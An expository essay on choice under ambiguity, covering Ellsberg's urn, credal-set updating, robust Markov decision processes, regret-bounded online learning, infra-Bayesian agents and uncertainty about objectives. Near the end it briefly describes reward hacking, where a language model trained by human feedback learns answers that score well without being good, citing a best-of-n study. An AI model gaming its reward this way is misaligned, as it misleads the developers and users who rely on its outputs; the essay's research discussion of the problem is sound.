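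Someone who follows the minimum rule only has to think ahead; she doesn't need a commitment or a special respect for plans. Once she holds A, adding B raises her lower expectation from −$5 to a certain $5, so she will accept B. If she declines A, she will decline B too and get nothing. Foreseeing this, she accepts A. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga credits Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with this point and concedes that the minimum rule escapes his argument, but adds that the rule can still require someone to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

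Thinking ahead saves the bettor from losing Elga's $5, but with Ellsberg's urn it leads her to refuse the news.

### Whether the reversals are irrational

The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, take such results as a reason to reject the usual choices on Ellsberg's urn. They adopt Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone analyses it for her without giving her new facts. These choices may pass the test while she considers them alone, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think she would be embarrassed to learn that they lead her either to pay for a worse bet or to avoid information.

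Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed preventing both by having a person drop whichever priors would make her abandon her plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that her beliefs would then depend on money she has already spent. To adapt their example to Ellsberg's urn, suppose the bettor may choose red or black after hearing whether the ball is yellow, and can pay $30 beforehand to add a prize of $100 on yellow. If she doesn't add the prize, she plans to choose red, and her plan is worth $33.33. Adding it would lead her to plan on black, which raises the value to $36.67 ($66.67 minus the $30), so she pays.

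When she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she must stop considering any urn with fewer than 15 black balls. The lowest chance is then 1/3 for both red and black, so she has no reason to switch. But if the addition had cost $40, she would not have bought it, would have chosen red, and would have kept considering every possible urn. The two cases differ only in an expense she can no longer recover.

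Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this disqualifies the set as a description of belief, because beliefs should change only in response to facts. Someone who follows Hanany and Klibanoff's method has to remember what she stood to gain in states that the news has ruled out. The infra-Bayesian update also keeps track of this, in a different way.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that no theory can fully combine three attractive features. The first is full generality in the attitudes to ambiguity it allows. The second is consequentialism, under which only what can still happen affects a choice. The third is dynamic consistency, which means that a person carries out the plan she thought best. Siniscalchi agrees that failing to look ahead is irrational, because it can lead to dominated choices. He also has some misgivings about abandoning consequentialism, but he regards the choice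 between the remaining theories as a matter of taste.

He also denies that a bettor who refuses news dislikes information. Suppose she must choose between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black alone, but can wait to hear whether the ball is yellow. If she waits, she collects if it is yellow and otherwise chooses red or black. Without the news, her best bet is red or yellow, worth $33.33. If she waits and can bind herself to choose black when the ball isn't yellow, she has a bet on black or yellow, worth $66.67, so the news is worth $33.33 to her. If she can't bind herself, she will switch to red, and the news is worth nothing. In the original example, the news would have been useless even to someone who could bind herself, so she refused it only to keep control over her later choice.

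Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. They argued that a smoker may sensibly throw away his cigarettes because he can't reason his craving away, but the bettor's set of priors is a model she made herself, and she can change it if she dislikes the choices it leads to. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should consider only preferences a person still has after thinking them over. If the bettor still prefers red after hearing the news, he sees no objective difference between her preference and the smoker's urge.

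I think Siniscalchi shows that the bettor doesn't contradict herself. She still needs a binding promise to get a benefit that a Bayesian gets without one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that Ellsberg's choices come from a habit that is useful against people who can rig the odds but is misapplied to urns that nobody can rig. That may be true of many of his subjects, but it doesn't help a grower who lacks evidence for a single prior. Hill notes that any weakness sets of priors have over time must be weighed against their ability to reflect how much evidence a person has.

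### Rectangular sets

In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified the sets of priors for which a person who follows the minimum rule and updates prior by prior never reverses her plan. Suppose the news will tell her which of several events E has occurred. The set P is rectangular if, for any two priors p and q in it, P also contains the prior that takes the probability of each event from p and the probabilities within each event from q:

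r(s) = p(E) q(s | E) for every state s in E

With such a set, an option's lower expectation satisfies

L(a) = min over p in P of Σ p(E) × [min over q in P of the expected payoff of a under q, given E]

The inner minimum is the value she will give the option after hearing the news. Because P allows any combination of p and q, the worst prior for the whole plan combines the worst prior for the news with the worst prior after each piece of news. Raising an option's value after some event therefore can't lower its value now, so she has no reason now to regret the choices she will make later.

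Ellsberg's urn fails this condition if the news is whether the ball is yellow. Under the prior for an urn with no black balls, the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3. Under the prior for an urn with no yellow balls, the chance of red given "not yellow" is also 1/3. Multiplying these two chances gives red a probability of 1/9, but every prior in the set gives red a probability of 1/3.

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, propose adding priors until the set is just large enough to be rectangular. For Ellsberg's urn, the new set lets the chance of "not yellow" and the chance of red given "not yellow" each vary independently from 1/3 to 1. The lowest chance of winning is still 1/3 for the bet on red or yellow but falls from 2/3 to 0 for the bet on black or yellow, because red may now be certain, so the bettor plans to choose red and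 keeps to her plan.

To be consistent in this way, she has to give up the only thing she knew for certain about the colours, which was that a third of the balls were red. Under the new set, the chance of red could be anything from 1/9 to 1. She also no longer makes the usual choice of black or yellow, which was a main reason for using a set of priors. The same repair for the matching coin would add priors under which heads had any probability from 0 to 1, so from the start she would have to doubt that the coin was fair.

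A set can be rectangular for one kind of news and not for another. The original set for Ellsberg's urn is rectangular if the news is whether the ball is red, because every prior in it gives red the same probability. A bettor who doesn't know what she will be told therefore can't tell which priors to add to make her set rectangular. Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that a theory of rational choice shouldn't apply only when information arrives in a convenient form.

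Rectangularity also limits what she can learn about the priors. Gilboa and Marinacci explain that it is a kind of independence, under which events in one period don't help her decide which expert to trust in the next. This is reasonable if a new cause of uncertainty appears each year. It is much less reasonable for a grower who thinks the chance of a wet summer is unknown but the same every year, because each summer's weather is evidence about that chance.

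### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers accept the same requirement because it lets them calculate long plans. In a Markov decision process, an agent in condition c takes an action a and receives a reward R(c, a). The system then moves to a new condition c′ with a probability that depends only on c and a. (Engineers call these conditions "states", but they are different from the states in the crop table.) For example, the condition might be whether a farm's soil is good or exhausted, and the action might be to plant the field or rest it.

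If she knows the probabilities, she can find the best plan with the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It defines the value of each condition as the best available sum of the present reward and the average value of the next condition, with the latter multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, studied the version for someone who knows only a set P(c, a) of possible distributions for each condition and action:

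V(c) = max over a of {R(c, a) + γ min over p in P(c, a) of Σ p(c′) V(c′)}

The planner starts with any guess at the values, computes the right side from it, and repeats the calculation with the result. Changing every future value by at most d changes each average by at most d, so it changes each minimum and maximum on the right side by at most γd. Each repetition therefore multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, and the guesses approach a single solution. She can find the inner minimum with the methods that robust optimisation uses for sets of distributions.

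The worst-case equation is correct only if the opponent can pick the worst distribution separately for every condition and action. Suppose the grower sows a hill field one year and a valley field the next. A wet summer pays 10 on the hill and nothing in the valley, and any other summer does the reverse. The chance of a wet summer, w, is the same in both years but could be anything from 0.2 to 0.5. Ignoring discounting, her expected total is 10w + 10(1 − w) = 10 for any w. The worst-case equation uses w = 0.2 for the hill year and w = 0.5 for the valley year, giving a total of 2 + 5 = 7.

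If she follows the worst-case equation, she accepts a neighbour's offer of a guaranteed 8 to rent the farm for the two years, even though farming is better by 2 under every prior she started with. Someone who judges Elga's bets one at a time makes the same mistake. The minimum for each part is calculated with a different value of the same unknown chance.

She could avoid the mistake by requiring w to be the same in both years, but in larger problems this can make the calculation intractable. When the same unknown chances affect many steps, the probabilities along each path multiply, and the expected payoff can become a function with many separate low points. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case for one fixed plan is NP-hard. No known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only moderately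 with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

They also showed that the planner can still calculate the best plan efficiently under a weaker assumption. The unknown probabilities for different actions in the same condition may depend on one another, as long as those for different conditions do not. The best plan may then involve choosing between actions at random. The weaker assumption would not help with the hill and valley fields, because their unknown chance connects two conditions.

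In 2025 Navdeep Kumar, Shie Mannor and colleagues found a class of sets that can connect different conditions and to which the general hardness result does not apply. These sets limit the total error across all the transition probabilities, much as Bertsimas and Sim's budget limits the total deviation in a constraint, so a large error in one condition leaves less room for errors elsewhere. They suit a planner whose errors are scattered and limited overall. They do not represent a single unknown chance that recurs every year, so the grower with two fields would still need to treat w as one quantity.

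## Learning with guarantees instead of a prior

All the rules so far start from something the grower believes before she sows, even if it is only a list of possible summers. If she sows every year, she can instead choose a method of learning and ask how badly it could do over many years, whatever the weather. Learning theorists measure this by cumulative regret, the shortfall against the single option that would have earned most over all T rounds:

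R = max_a Σ u_t(a) − Σ u_t(a_t)

Here u_t(a) is the payoff of option a in round t, and a_t is the option the learner chose. This benchmark is a single crop sown every year, whereas Savage's regret compares a crop with the best one for that particular summer. If a method keeps R growing more slowly than T for every sequence of payoffs, its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero with no prior assumed.

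The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that a learner whose choices are predictable can't have such a guarantee. Suppose there are two options, and in each round an opponent gives a payoff of 0 to the one the learner is about to choose and 1 to the other. After T rounds the learner's total is 0, but the two options' payoffs add up to T, so always choosing the better option would have given at least T/2. The opponent can't do this if the learner chooses at random and the opponent must set the payoffs before seeing the choice.

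### Exponential weights

The best-known method of this kind is exponential weights, also called Hedge. It needs payoffs between 0 and 1, so the grower divides every number in the crop table by 18.

1. Give each of the N options a weight of 1.
2. Choose an option at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights.
3. Find out what every option would have paid this round, and multiply each weight by e^(η × payoff).
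4. Go back to step 2.

The learning rate η determines how strongly the learner reacts to each result. The grower can carry out step 3 because, once she has seen the summer, she can look up in the table what each crop would have paid. Over ten years, a suitable η is about 0.94. After a wet first summer, the weights are 2.55 for A, 1.97 for B and 1.37 for C, so the chance that she sows A next rises from 33 to 43 percent. If the second summer is dry, A's chance falls back to 39 percent.

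To see why this works, let M be the learner's expected total payoff and G the total of the best single option. In each round the sum of the weights grows by a factor equal to the average of e^(η × payoff) under the learner's probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma, an inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, limits this factor to exp(ηm + η²/8), where m is the learner's expected payoff in that round. The sum starts at N, so after T rounds it is at most N exp(ηM + η²T/8). It is also at least e^(ηG), the weight of the best option alone. Taking logarithms gives

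G − M ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the expected regret is then at most

√((T/2) ln N)

With three options and 1,000 rounds, this is about 23. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves a bound twice as large by a simpler argument, and shows that no learner can do much better than the smaller bound. If fair coins decide every payoff, any learner's expected total is T/2, but the luckiest of the N options earns more. As N and T grow, its lead approaches √((T/2) ln N).

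The bound depends only weakly on the number of options. *Online Discrete Optimization in Social Networks in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (Raginsky and Nedić, 2013) describes a driver who picks a route each day through traffic that varies arbitrarily. With a million routes and 1,000 days, the bound is about 83, less than four times the bound for three options.

The guarantee is much weaker over a short run. In the units of the crop table, it limits the average shortfall to 0.42 a year over 1,000 years, but only to 2.4 a year over 30 years. If the three summers were equally common, a grower who chose her crop at random each year would fall short of A by only about 0.44 a year on average. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a farmer, though it might be useful to someone who makes thousands of small decisions a day.

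The starting weights need not be equal. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) notes that one can regard them as a prior over the options. If the best option starts with a share q of the total weight, ln(1/q) replaces ln N in the inequality, so the guarantee still holds under a bad prior but is weaker. A grower who gave the best crop a starting share of 1 percent and kept the same η would raise her limit over 1,000 rounds from 23 to about 61.

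A Bayesian may ask, as with maximin, whether the method hides a prior. Raginsky and Nedić use regret as their criterion because no probabilities are available. Drawing on earlier results, they show that under mild conditions the smallest regret a learner can guarantee equals the regret she must expect under the worst prior over whole sequences of payoffs. The fair coins come close to being such a prior. Someone who believed that fair coins determined the payoffs would have no reason to learn, since past rounds would not help her predict the next one, so it would be odd to attribute that belief to someone who uses exponential weights.

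Often a learner sees only the payoff of the option she chose. A doctor learns how a patient responded to one treatment, not how he would have responded to another. This is called a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, and the options are called arms. The learner can still use exponential weights if she converts the payoff she sees to a loss (1 minus the payoff), divides it by the probability with which she chose that arm, and records 0 for the other arms. If an arm has a loss of 0.6 and a 20 percent chance of being chosen, she records 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. These estimates are right on average but vary more, so the bound rises to √(2NT ln N), or about 81 for three arms and 1,000 rounds.

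### Online convex optimisation

The grower could also split her field between crops in proportion to their weights, which would earn the expected payoff without randomising. Her decision is then a point in a convex set, and her payoff is a linear function of it. Online convex optimisation generalises this problem. In each round the learner picks a point x_t from a convex set and then sees a convex loss function ℓ_t. Her regret is her total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed point.

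One method is online gradient descent. After each round, the learner moves a small step in the direction that would have reduced her loss:

x_(t+1) = x_t − ηg_t

where g_t is the gradient of ℓ_t at x_t. If this takes her outside the set, she goes to the nearest point inside it. Let D be the largest distance between two points in the set and G the largest size of a gradient. For any fixed point u, each step changes her squared distance from u by at most −2ηg_t · (x_t − u) + η²G². Because the loss is convex, g_t · (x_t − u) is at least ℓ_t(x_t) − ℓ_t(u). Adding up the rounds therefore gives

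regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

which equals DG√T when η = D/(G√T).

The newsvendor can use this without knowing the distribution of demand. An unsold paper costs her 4 and a missed sale costs her 6, so G is 6, and if she never orders more than 200 papers, D is 200. Over 1,000 days, the step size η is about 1.05. She raises her next order by about 6.3 papers whenever she sells out and lowers it by about 4.2 whenever she has papers left, so she doesn't need to know how many more she could have sold. The steps balance when she sells out on 40 percent of days, which is also what she would aim for if she had full records and trusted them. Her average daily cost is guaranteed to be within 38 of the best fixed order's after 1,000 days, and within 12 after 10,000 if she uses the step size for that period.

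Exponential weights and gradient descent belong to the same family of methods but measure distance differently, which matters when there are many options. The *Lecture Notes* (2019) on optimisation for machine learning give regret bounds for N options and T rounds that grow with √(NT) for gradient descent and √(T ln N) for exponential weights. With 1,000 options and 1,000 rounds, the gradient descent bound is about 1,400, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1,000, and the exponential weights bound is about 59.

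### What the benchmark leaves out

Low regret means only that the learner did nearly as well as the best fixed option. Suppose wet and dry summers alternate. Sowing A every year earns an average of 9, while switching between A and C to match the pattern earns 12. A grower with low regret is guaranteed only about 9, unless she thinks to include "switch every year" in her list of options.

The benchmark also takes the sequence of payoffs as given, which can be badly misleading when the learner's choices affect later payoffs. Suppose C pays 6 and A pays 8, but sowing A exhausts the soil, so that every crop pays 5 less the following year. A grower who always sows A settles at 3 a year, while one who always sows C gets 6. Yet the first grower has no regret, because given the state of the soil each year, A paid 2 more than C would have. Raginsky and Nedić's model excludes such cases because its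 environment does not react to the learner. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) remarks that regret has a much clearer meaning when the opponent fixes his choices in advance.

Finally, the bound grows with the range of the payoffs. If an option's payoff can be anything from −1,000 to 1, the limit of 23 becomes about 23,000, which allows more than twenty losses of 1,000. Someone who must avoid even one such loss needs a different kind of guarantee.

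### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A Bayesian can learn in environments that react to her, but she has to assume realisability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses she considers. If it isn't, she may become confidently wrong. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites Brittany Gelb's 2025 posts on this risk.

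Suppose the grower considers two hypotheses, that each summer is wet with probability 0.2 or that each summer is wet with probability 0.9. Under both, mixed and dry summers are equally likely. In fact, wet and dry summers alternate. If she starts with equal probabilities, after 30 years she will think the first hypothesis is about 5,600 times as likely as the second, and more years of the same pattern will make her more certain. C is the best crop under that hypothesis, so she keeps sowing C and averages 6, although A would average 9.

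Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, proposed infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a response. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor argues that a learner can't have a hypothesis that perfectly describes the world it is part of, because a world that contains the learner is always harder to compute than the learner is. But the world may have simple properties that the learner can discover. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis specifies one such property and leaves everything else open. Formally, it is a credal set containing every distribution that has the property.

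For the grower, one hypothesis could be that at least one of any two successive summers is wet. This is true of the alternating weather and of many other weather patterns. It implies that sowing A every year will average at least 9 over any even number of years. She still needs one of her hypotheses to be true, so this approach weakens the realisability assumption but doesn't remove it.

She can also have a prior over hypotheses. If hypothesis H_i has probability ζ_i, the score of a plan is

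Σ ζ_i × (lowest expected payoff of the plan over the distributions in H_i)

This rule reduces to ordinary expected utility when each hypothesis contains a single distribution, and to Gilboa and Schmeidler's minimum rule when there is only one hypothesis. Between these extremes, the learner assumes the worst only about what her hypotheses leave unspecified.

### The meteor

A reader of Diffractor's introduction raised a problem with assuming the worst. If someone playing a bandit game has Knightian uncertainty about whether a meteor will crash through the ceiling and kill her, the worst case is death whichever arm she pulls. All arms then have the same score, so she has no reason to play well.

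Diffractor answers this by putting the meteor in a separate hypothesis. Suppose the player assigns 95 percent probability to the game working normally and 5 percent to "anything could happen". Every arm has the same lowest score under the second hypothesis, so it adds the same amount to every total and doesn't change which arm scores highest. A hypothesis that everything will be wonderful whatever she does doesn't change it either. This seems right, since a Bayesian would ignore such hypotheses too.

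The reader replied that some actions, such as saying goodbye to family, may still matter a little when one is doomed. Diffractor agreed that someone with full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would spend a lot of time on goodbyes. With a prior, she would say goodbye only if she gave up little in the normal world by doing so. Suppose a phone call makes the normal world worse by 0.1 and the doomed world better by 1. She makes the call if the probability of doom is 10 percent, but not if it is 5 percent.

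I think a harder version of the objection remains. Suppose a shelter would protect the player from most meteors but not from the largest. The hypothesis that "anything could happen" includes the largest meteor, so her lowest score is the same with or without the shelter. The hypothesis therefore doesn't affect her choice, even though that choice could well save her life. She can fix this by adding a hypothesis about smaller meteors and giving it a probability. But then her safety depends on whether she thought of that hypothesis and what probability she gave it, and she had started judging options by their worst cases because she distrusted such probabilities.

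### The infra-Bayesian update

Learning requires a way to revise a credal set, and prior-by-prior updating made the bettor on Ellsberg's urn abandon her plan. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping a record of what she would have gained if the news had been different. In the simplest version, each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ a scale factor and b a number called the offset. Its value for a plan is

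λ × (expected payoff under μ) + b

When the learner finds out that an event L has occurred, she changes each pair as follows:

- She removes from λμ all outcomes outside L, without scaling up the rest.
- She adds to b the amount that those outcomes had been contributing to the value of her plan.

The bettor's ticket pays $100 if the ball is yellow or matches her choice of red or black, and she has just heard that it isn't yellow. If the urn holds k black balls, it holds 60 − k yellow ones, so the offset is 100 × (60 − k)/90. Choosing black adds 100 × k/90 to the offset, and choosing red adds 100 × 30/90.

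| Black balls in the urn | Offset from yellow | Value of naming black | Value of naming red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $66.67 | $66.67 | $100 |
| 30 | $33.33 | $66.67 | $66.67 |
| 60 | $0 | $66.67 | $33.33 |

The lowest value is $66.67 for black and $33.33 for red, as before the draw, so she stays with black. Under prior-by-prior updating, the urn with no black balls made her switch. That urn now has the largest offset because it is also the one in which she was most likely to win on yellow.

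The same thing happens with any plan and any news. The update moves part of each pair's value into the offset but doesn't change the total, so the plan with the highest lower expectation before the news still has it afterwards. A last step rescales the set so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1, which never changes the ranking.

Diffractor gives an example in which the observation is equally likely in every environment in the set, so neither Bayes' rule nor maximum likelihood can help. A player sees a fair coin and says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, she gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin shows tails she gets 0.5 whatever she says, and if it shows heads she gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". She has no probabilities for the two environments, and plans to say "tails"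 if she sees tails. The coin shows heads. Each answer now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so these payoffs alone don't favour either answer. She therefore also counts the tails branch, which was worth 0.5 to her in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. The heads branch also had probability one half, so she adds these values to half the payoff for her answer. The lowest total is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so she says "tails".

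Because of the offset, her choice depends on things that can no longer happen. If the bettor's ticket had no prize on yellow, every offset would be 0 and she would name red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to Hanany and Klibanoff's method because it made the bettor's beliefs depend on what she had already paid for. Here, what she has paid for affects the offset, but she keeps every urn in her set. That answers the objection about beliefs, but two people who face the same bets from now on may still choose differently. Siniscalchi's argument implies that they must if they are to keep to their plans.

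### Regret against a guaranteed payoff

A learner with such hypotheses can't expect to do as well as the best option in hindsight. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) uses a weaker benchmark. Each arm has its own credal set of distributions over outcomes, and in each round an opponent may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, depending on everything that has happened so far. The learner doesn't know the sets, only a class of hypotheses about them. The paper measures the learner's regret against the highest expected payoff the learner could have guaranteed by knowing the sets from the start. The best option in hindsight isn't defined in this problem, because the opponent decides what happens only for the arm actually chosen.

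Kosoy's main example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. In a simplified version, residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema. Their expected total number of trips is fixed but unknown, and they split it between the two destinations unpredictably, possibly depending on the lights. A third road carries an expected amount of traffic that is also fixed but unknown. The city can learn the two expected values, and it assumes the worst about the split.

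Older methods don't fit this problem. Stochastic bandit methods need each setting to have a fixed distribution of results, but the split keeps changing. Exponential weights need a finite number of options, but the timings vary continuously, and a tiny change might alter the traffic abruptly. The regret of Kosoy's algorithm in this example grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

The result requires hypotheses whose credal sets come from linear conditions on expected outcomes, like the fixed total of trips. The learner usually also needs to observe more than her payoff. Kosoy reports that hypotheses that only limit the expected payoff often have poor regret bounds.

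Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend this to a general theory that also covers tasks of several steps. For those tasks, they don't measure regret against the best choice in hindsight, because earlier work found problems in which that regret must grow exponentially with the length of the task. Their theory adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which is small if the learner can always act in a way that either earns nearly as much as she could have guaranteed or helps her tell the hypotheses apart. Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't meet, but together they determine for which classes of hypotheses regret can grow like T raised to a power below 1.

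For one kind of multi-step task, they reduce the growth of regret over T rounds from T^(2/3) to T^(1/2). With a thousand times as many rounds, total regret grows about 32-fold instead of 100-fold. They do not address how long the calculation takes, and it is an open question whether a fast algorithm can achieve similar growth.

If the environment isn't hostile, the learner loses less than one might expect by using the weaker benchmark. Suppose each of the grower's hypotheses sets a minimum chance of a wet summer, with mixed and dry summers splitting the rest equally. If the minimum is 0.30, the most she can guarantee is 6.45, by sowing A. Now suppose the chance is in fact 0.50 every year. The hypotheses with minimums of 0.30 and 0.50 are then both true, and under the second, A guarantees 9.75. A method with low regret for every hypothesis must therefore earn about 9.75 a year. Appel and Kosoy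 point out that, in general, such a learner does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis allows.

### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof of concept of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. It stores only the corners of each set, because the lowest value always occurs at a corner and the update never creates new corners. It behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent when they gave it a single distribution.

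In one test the agent chose between two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change every round. The first arm's chance was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some pulled the first arm and risked an average of 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed chances would also have pulled the second arm, so this test shows the danger of a very dogmatic prior more than any advantage over Bayesian methods.

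Another test involved a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents had to learn which was which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better but did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents had priors over both. The "greedy" ones always took the action with the highest expected payoff.

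| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian with the correct prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Making the Bayesian explore more, by having it act on hypotheses sampled according to their probability, hardly helped when the prior was wrong. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds an average of 0.4 to regret, so its regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

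The disaster depends on a prior that gives a risky world very little probability. The reported figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each time an agent pulls the trapped arm. On those numbers, the better arm gains 0.4 a round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A greedy Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would therefore avoid that arm if it gave a risky world a probability above 4 percent. A prior of one half, or even one tenth, on a risky world would have made it as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The test supports infra-Bayesian methods only for a designer who might otherwise be nearly certain that the world is safe, and who would accept losing the better arm's gain if it is.

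Aryal and colleagues also say that their agent's regret bounds are linear, so its total shortfall can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. In the test with changing chances, this is partly because they compare the agent with someone who knows the true chances. If the first arm yielded 0.7 and the second 0.4 in every round, the agent's regret would be 0.3 a round by that standard and zero by Kosoy's, since 0.4 is the most it could have guaranteed. Their agent also handles only stateless problems, in which an action has no effect on the situation the agent faces next. This excludes the grower who wears out her soil by sowing A, and most of the environments that motivated infra-Bayesianism.

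## When the objective itself is unknown

In most of the problems so far, the chooser knows what each result is worth to her, even if she can't tell which result she will get. A grower doesn't know what each result is worth if she can't tell whether her household will need cash or food next winter. AI developers have the same difficulty when they train a system to maximise a reward function, a rule that gives each result a number, because they often can't write a rule that captures what they want.

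### Averaging the candidates

Suppose the grower is away and her farm manager must choose a plan. Plan X scores 10 if the household needs cash and 2 if it needs food. Plan Y scores 4 and 3 in the same two cases. He thinks the two needs are equally likely, so he picks X, which has an expected score of 6, compared with 3.5 for Y.

In general, let q_i be the probability that R_i is the right reward function, and let V(π, R) be the expected total reward of plan π under R. Then

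Σ q_i V(π, R_i) = V(π, Σ q_i R_i)

because a total reward is a sum, and averaging before adding gives the same answer as averaging afterwards. Someone who maximises expected value and can learn nothing more therefore acts exactly as if he were certain that the average reward function was right.

So being unsure of the objective doesn't make the manager cautious. Suppose plan Z scores 100 if the household needs cash and −80 if it needs food. Its average is 10, so he picks it over X, even though he thinks it has an even chance of ruining the household. This is no mistake if the odds and scores are right, but if they are guesses, he is risking the household's ruin on those guesses.

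His uncertainty affects his behaviour more if he can reduce it. If X and Y are the only plans, a phone call to the grower would let him choose X for cash and Y for food. This raises the average from 6 to 6.5, so the call is worth up to 0.5 to him. A machine that is unsure of its reward function has a similar reason to ask people questions and accept their corrections, but only while it expects to learn more from them.

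### The optimiser's curse

The manager's scores are probably estimates, so the optimiser's curse affects him as it does planners who trust their data too much. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 1. The highest estimate then averages about 1.54, rising to about 2.51 with 100 options and about 3.24 with 1,000.

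A Bayesian can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the value she expected beforehand. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 2 with a standard error of 2 becomes 2/(1 + 4) = 0.4, while an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 becomes 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The second option now ranks higher. The Bayesian turns down the less certain option only because her best guess of its value is lower. The correction works only if her prior and her standard errors are about right.

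In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a language model's answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. If the language model learns to produce answers that score well but aren't good, researchers call this reward hacking.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the effect with best-of-n sampling. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a small language model's accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and had fallen to 71.5 percent when the reward model chose from 512 answers. The simple version of the curse, in which the errors in all the scores follow the same normal distribution, can't explain that fall. Under that version, the winning score would be too high, but choosing from more answers would not make the chosen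 answer worse on average. The reward model must have made larger errors on the unusual answers that appear only in large samples.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm, because the stated objective and the training process both depart from what developers intend in unknown ways. It concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. The argument supports stopping early but doesn't establish how early, because if the harmful point can't be located in advance, neither can a limit that is sure to fall below it.

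### Candidates without a common scale

Someone who distrusts the odds can apply maximin to the candidate reward functions and score each plan by its lowest result under any of them. The manager then picks Y over X, because Y's lowest score is 3 and X's is 2.

However, the size of the numbers in a reward function is partly arbitrary. If he multiplies every food score by ten, the food objective ranks all plans, and all lotteries over plans, as before. X now scores 10 and 20, and Y scores 4 and 30.

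| Rule | Original scores | Food scores multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | X (6 against 3.5) | Y (17 against 15) |
| Maximin | Y (3 against 2) | X (10 against 4) |
| Minimax regret | X (largest regret 1 against 6) | Y (largest regret 6 against 10) |

The change of units reverses all three choices. Maximin and minimax regret disagree both times, and they switch in opposite directions.

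Maximin also fails bonus invariance here, as it did with the drainage charge. If the manager adds 10 to every food score, he switches from Y to X. Maximin therefore needs a common zero as well as a common unit.

One remedy is to rescale each objective so that its worst available plan scores 0 and its best scores 1. With only X and Y available, each plan then scores 1 under one objective and 0 under the other, so they tie. But if plan Z is also available, X averages about 0.53 and Y 0.50, so X ranks above Y. The seed merchant's crop E caused the same problem for minimax regret. Giving every objective the same spread of scores across the plans has a similar fault, because listing several near-copies of one plan changes the spread.

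The manager could also ask the grower how much cash would make up for losing a sack of grain. Her answer would set a unit that doesn't depend on which plans are available. This is the most meaningful remedy, but it requires a judgement about value that maximin seemed to make unnecessary.

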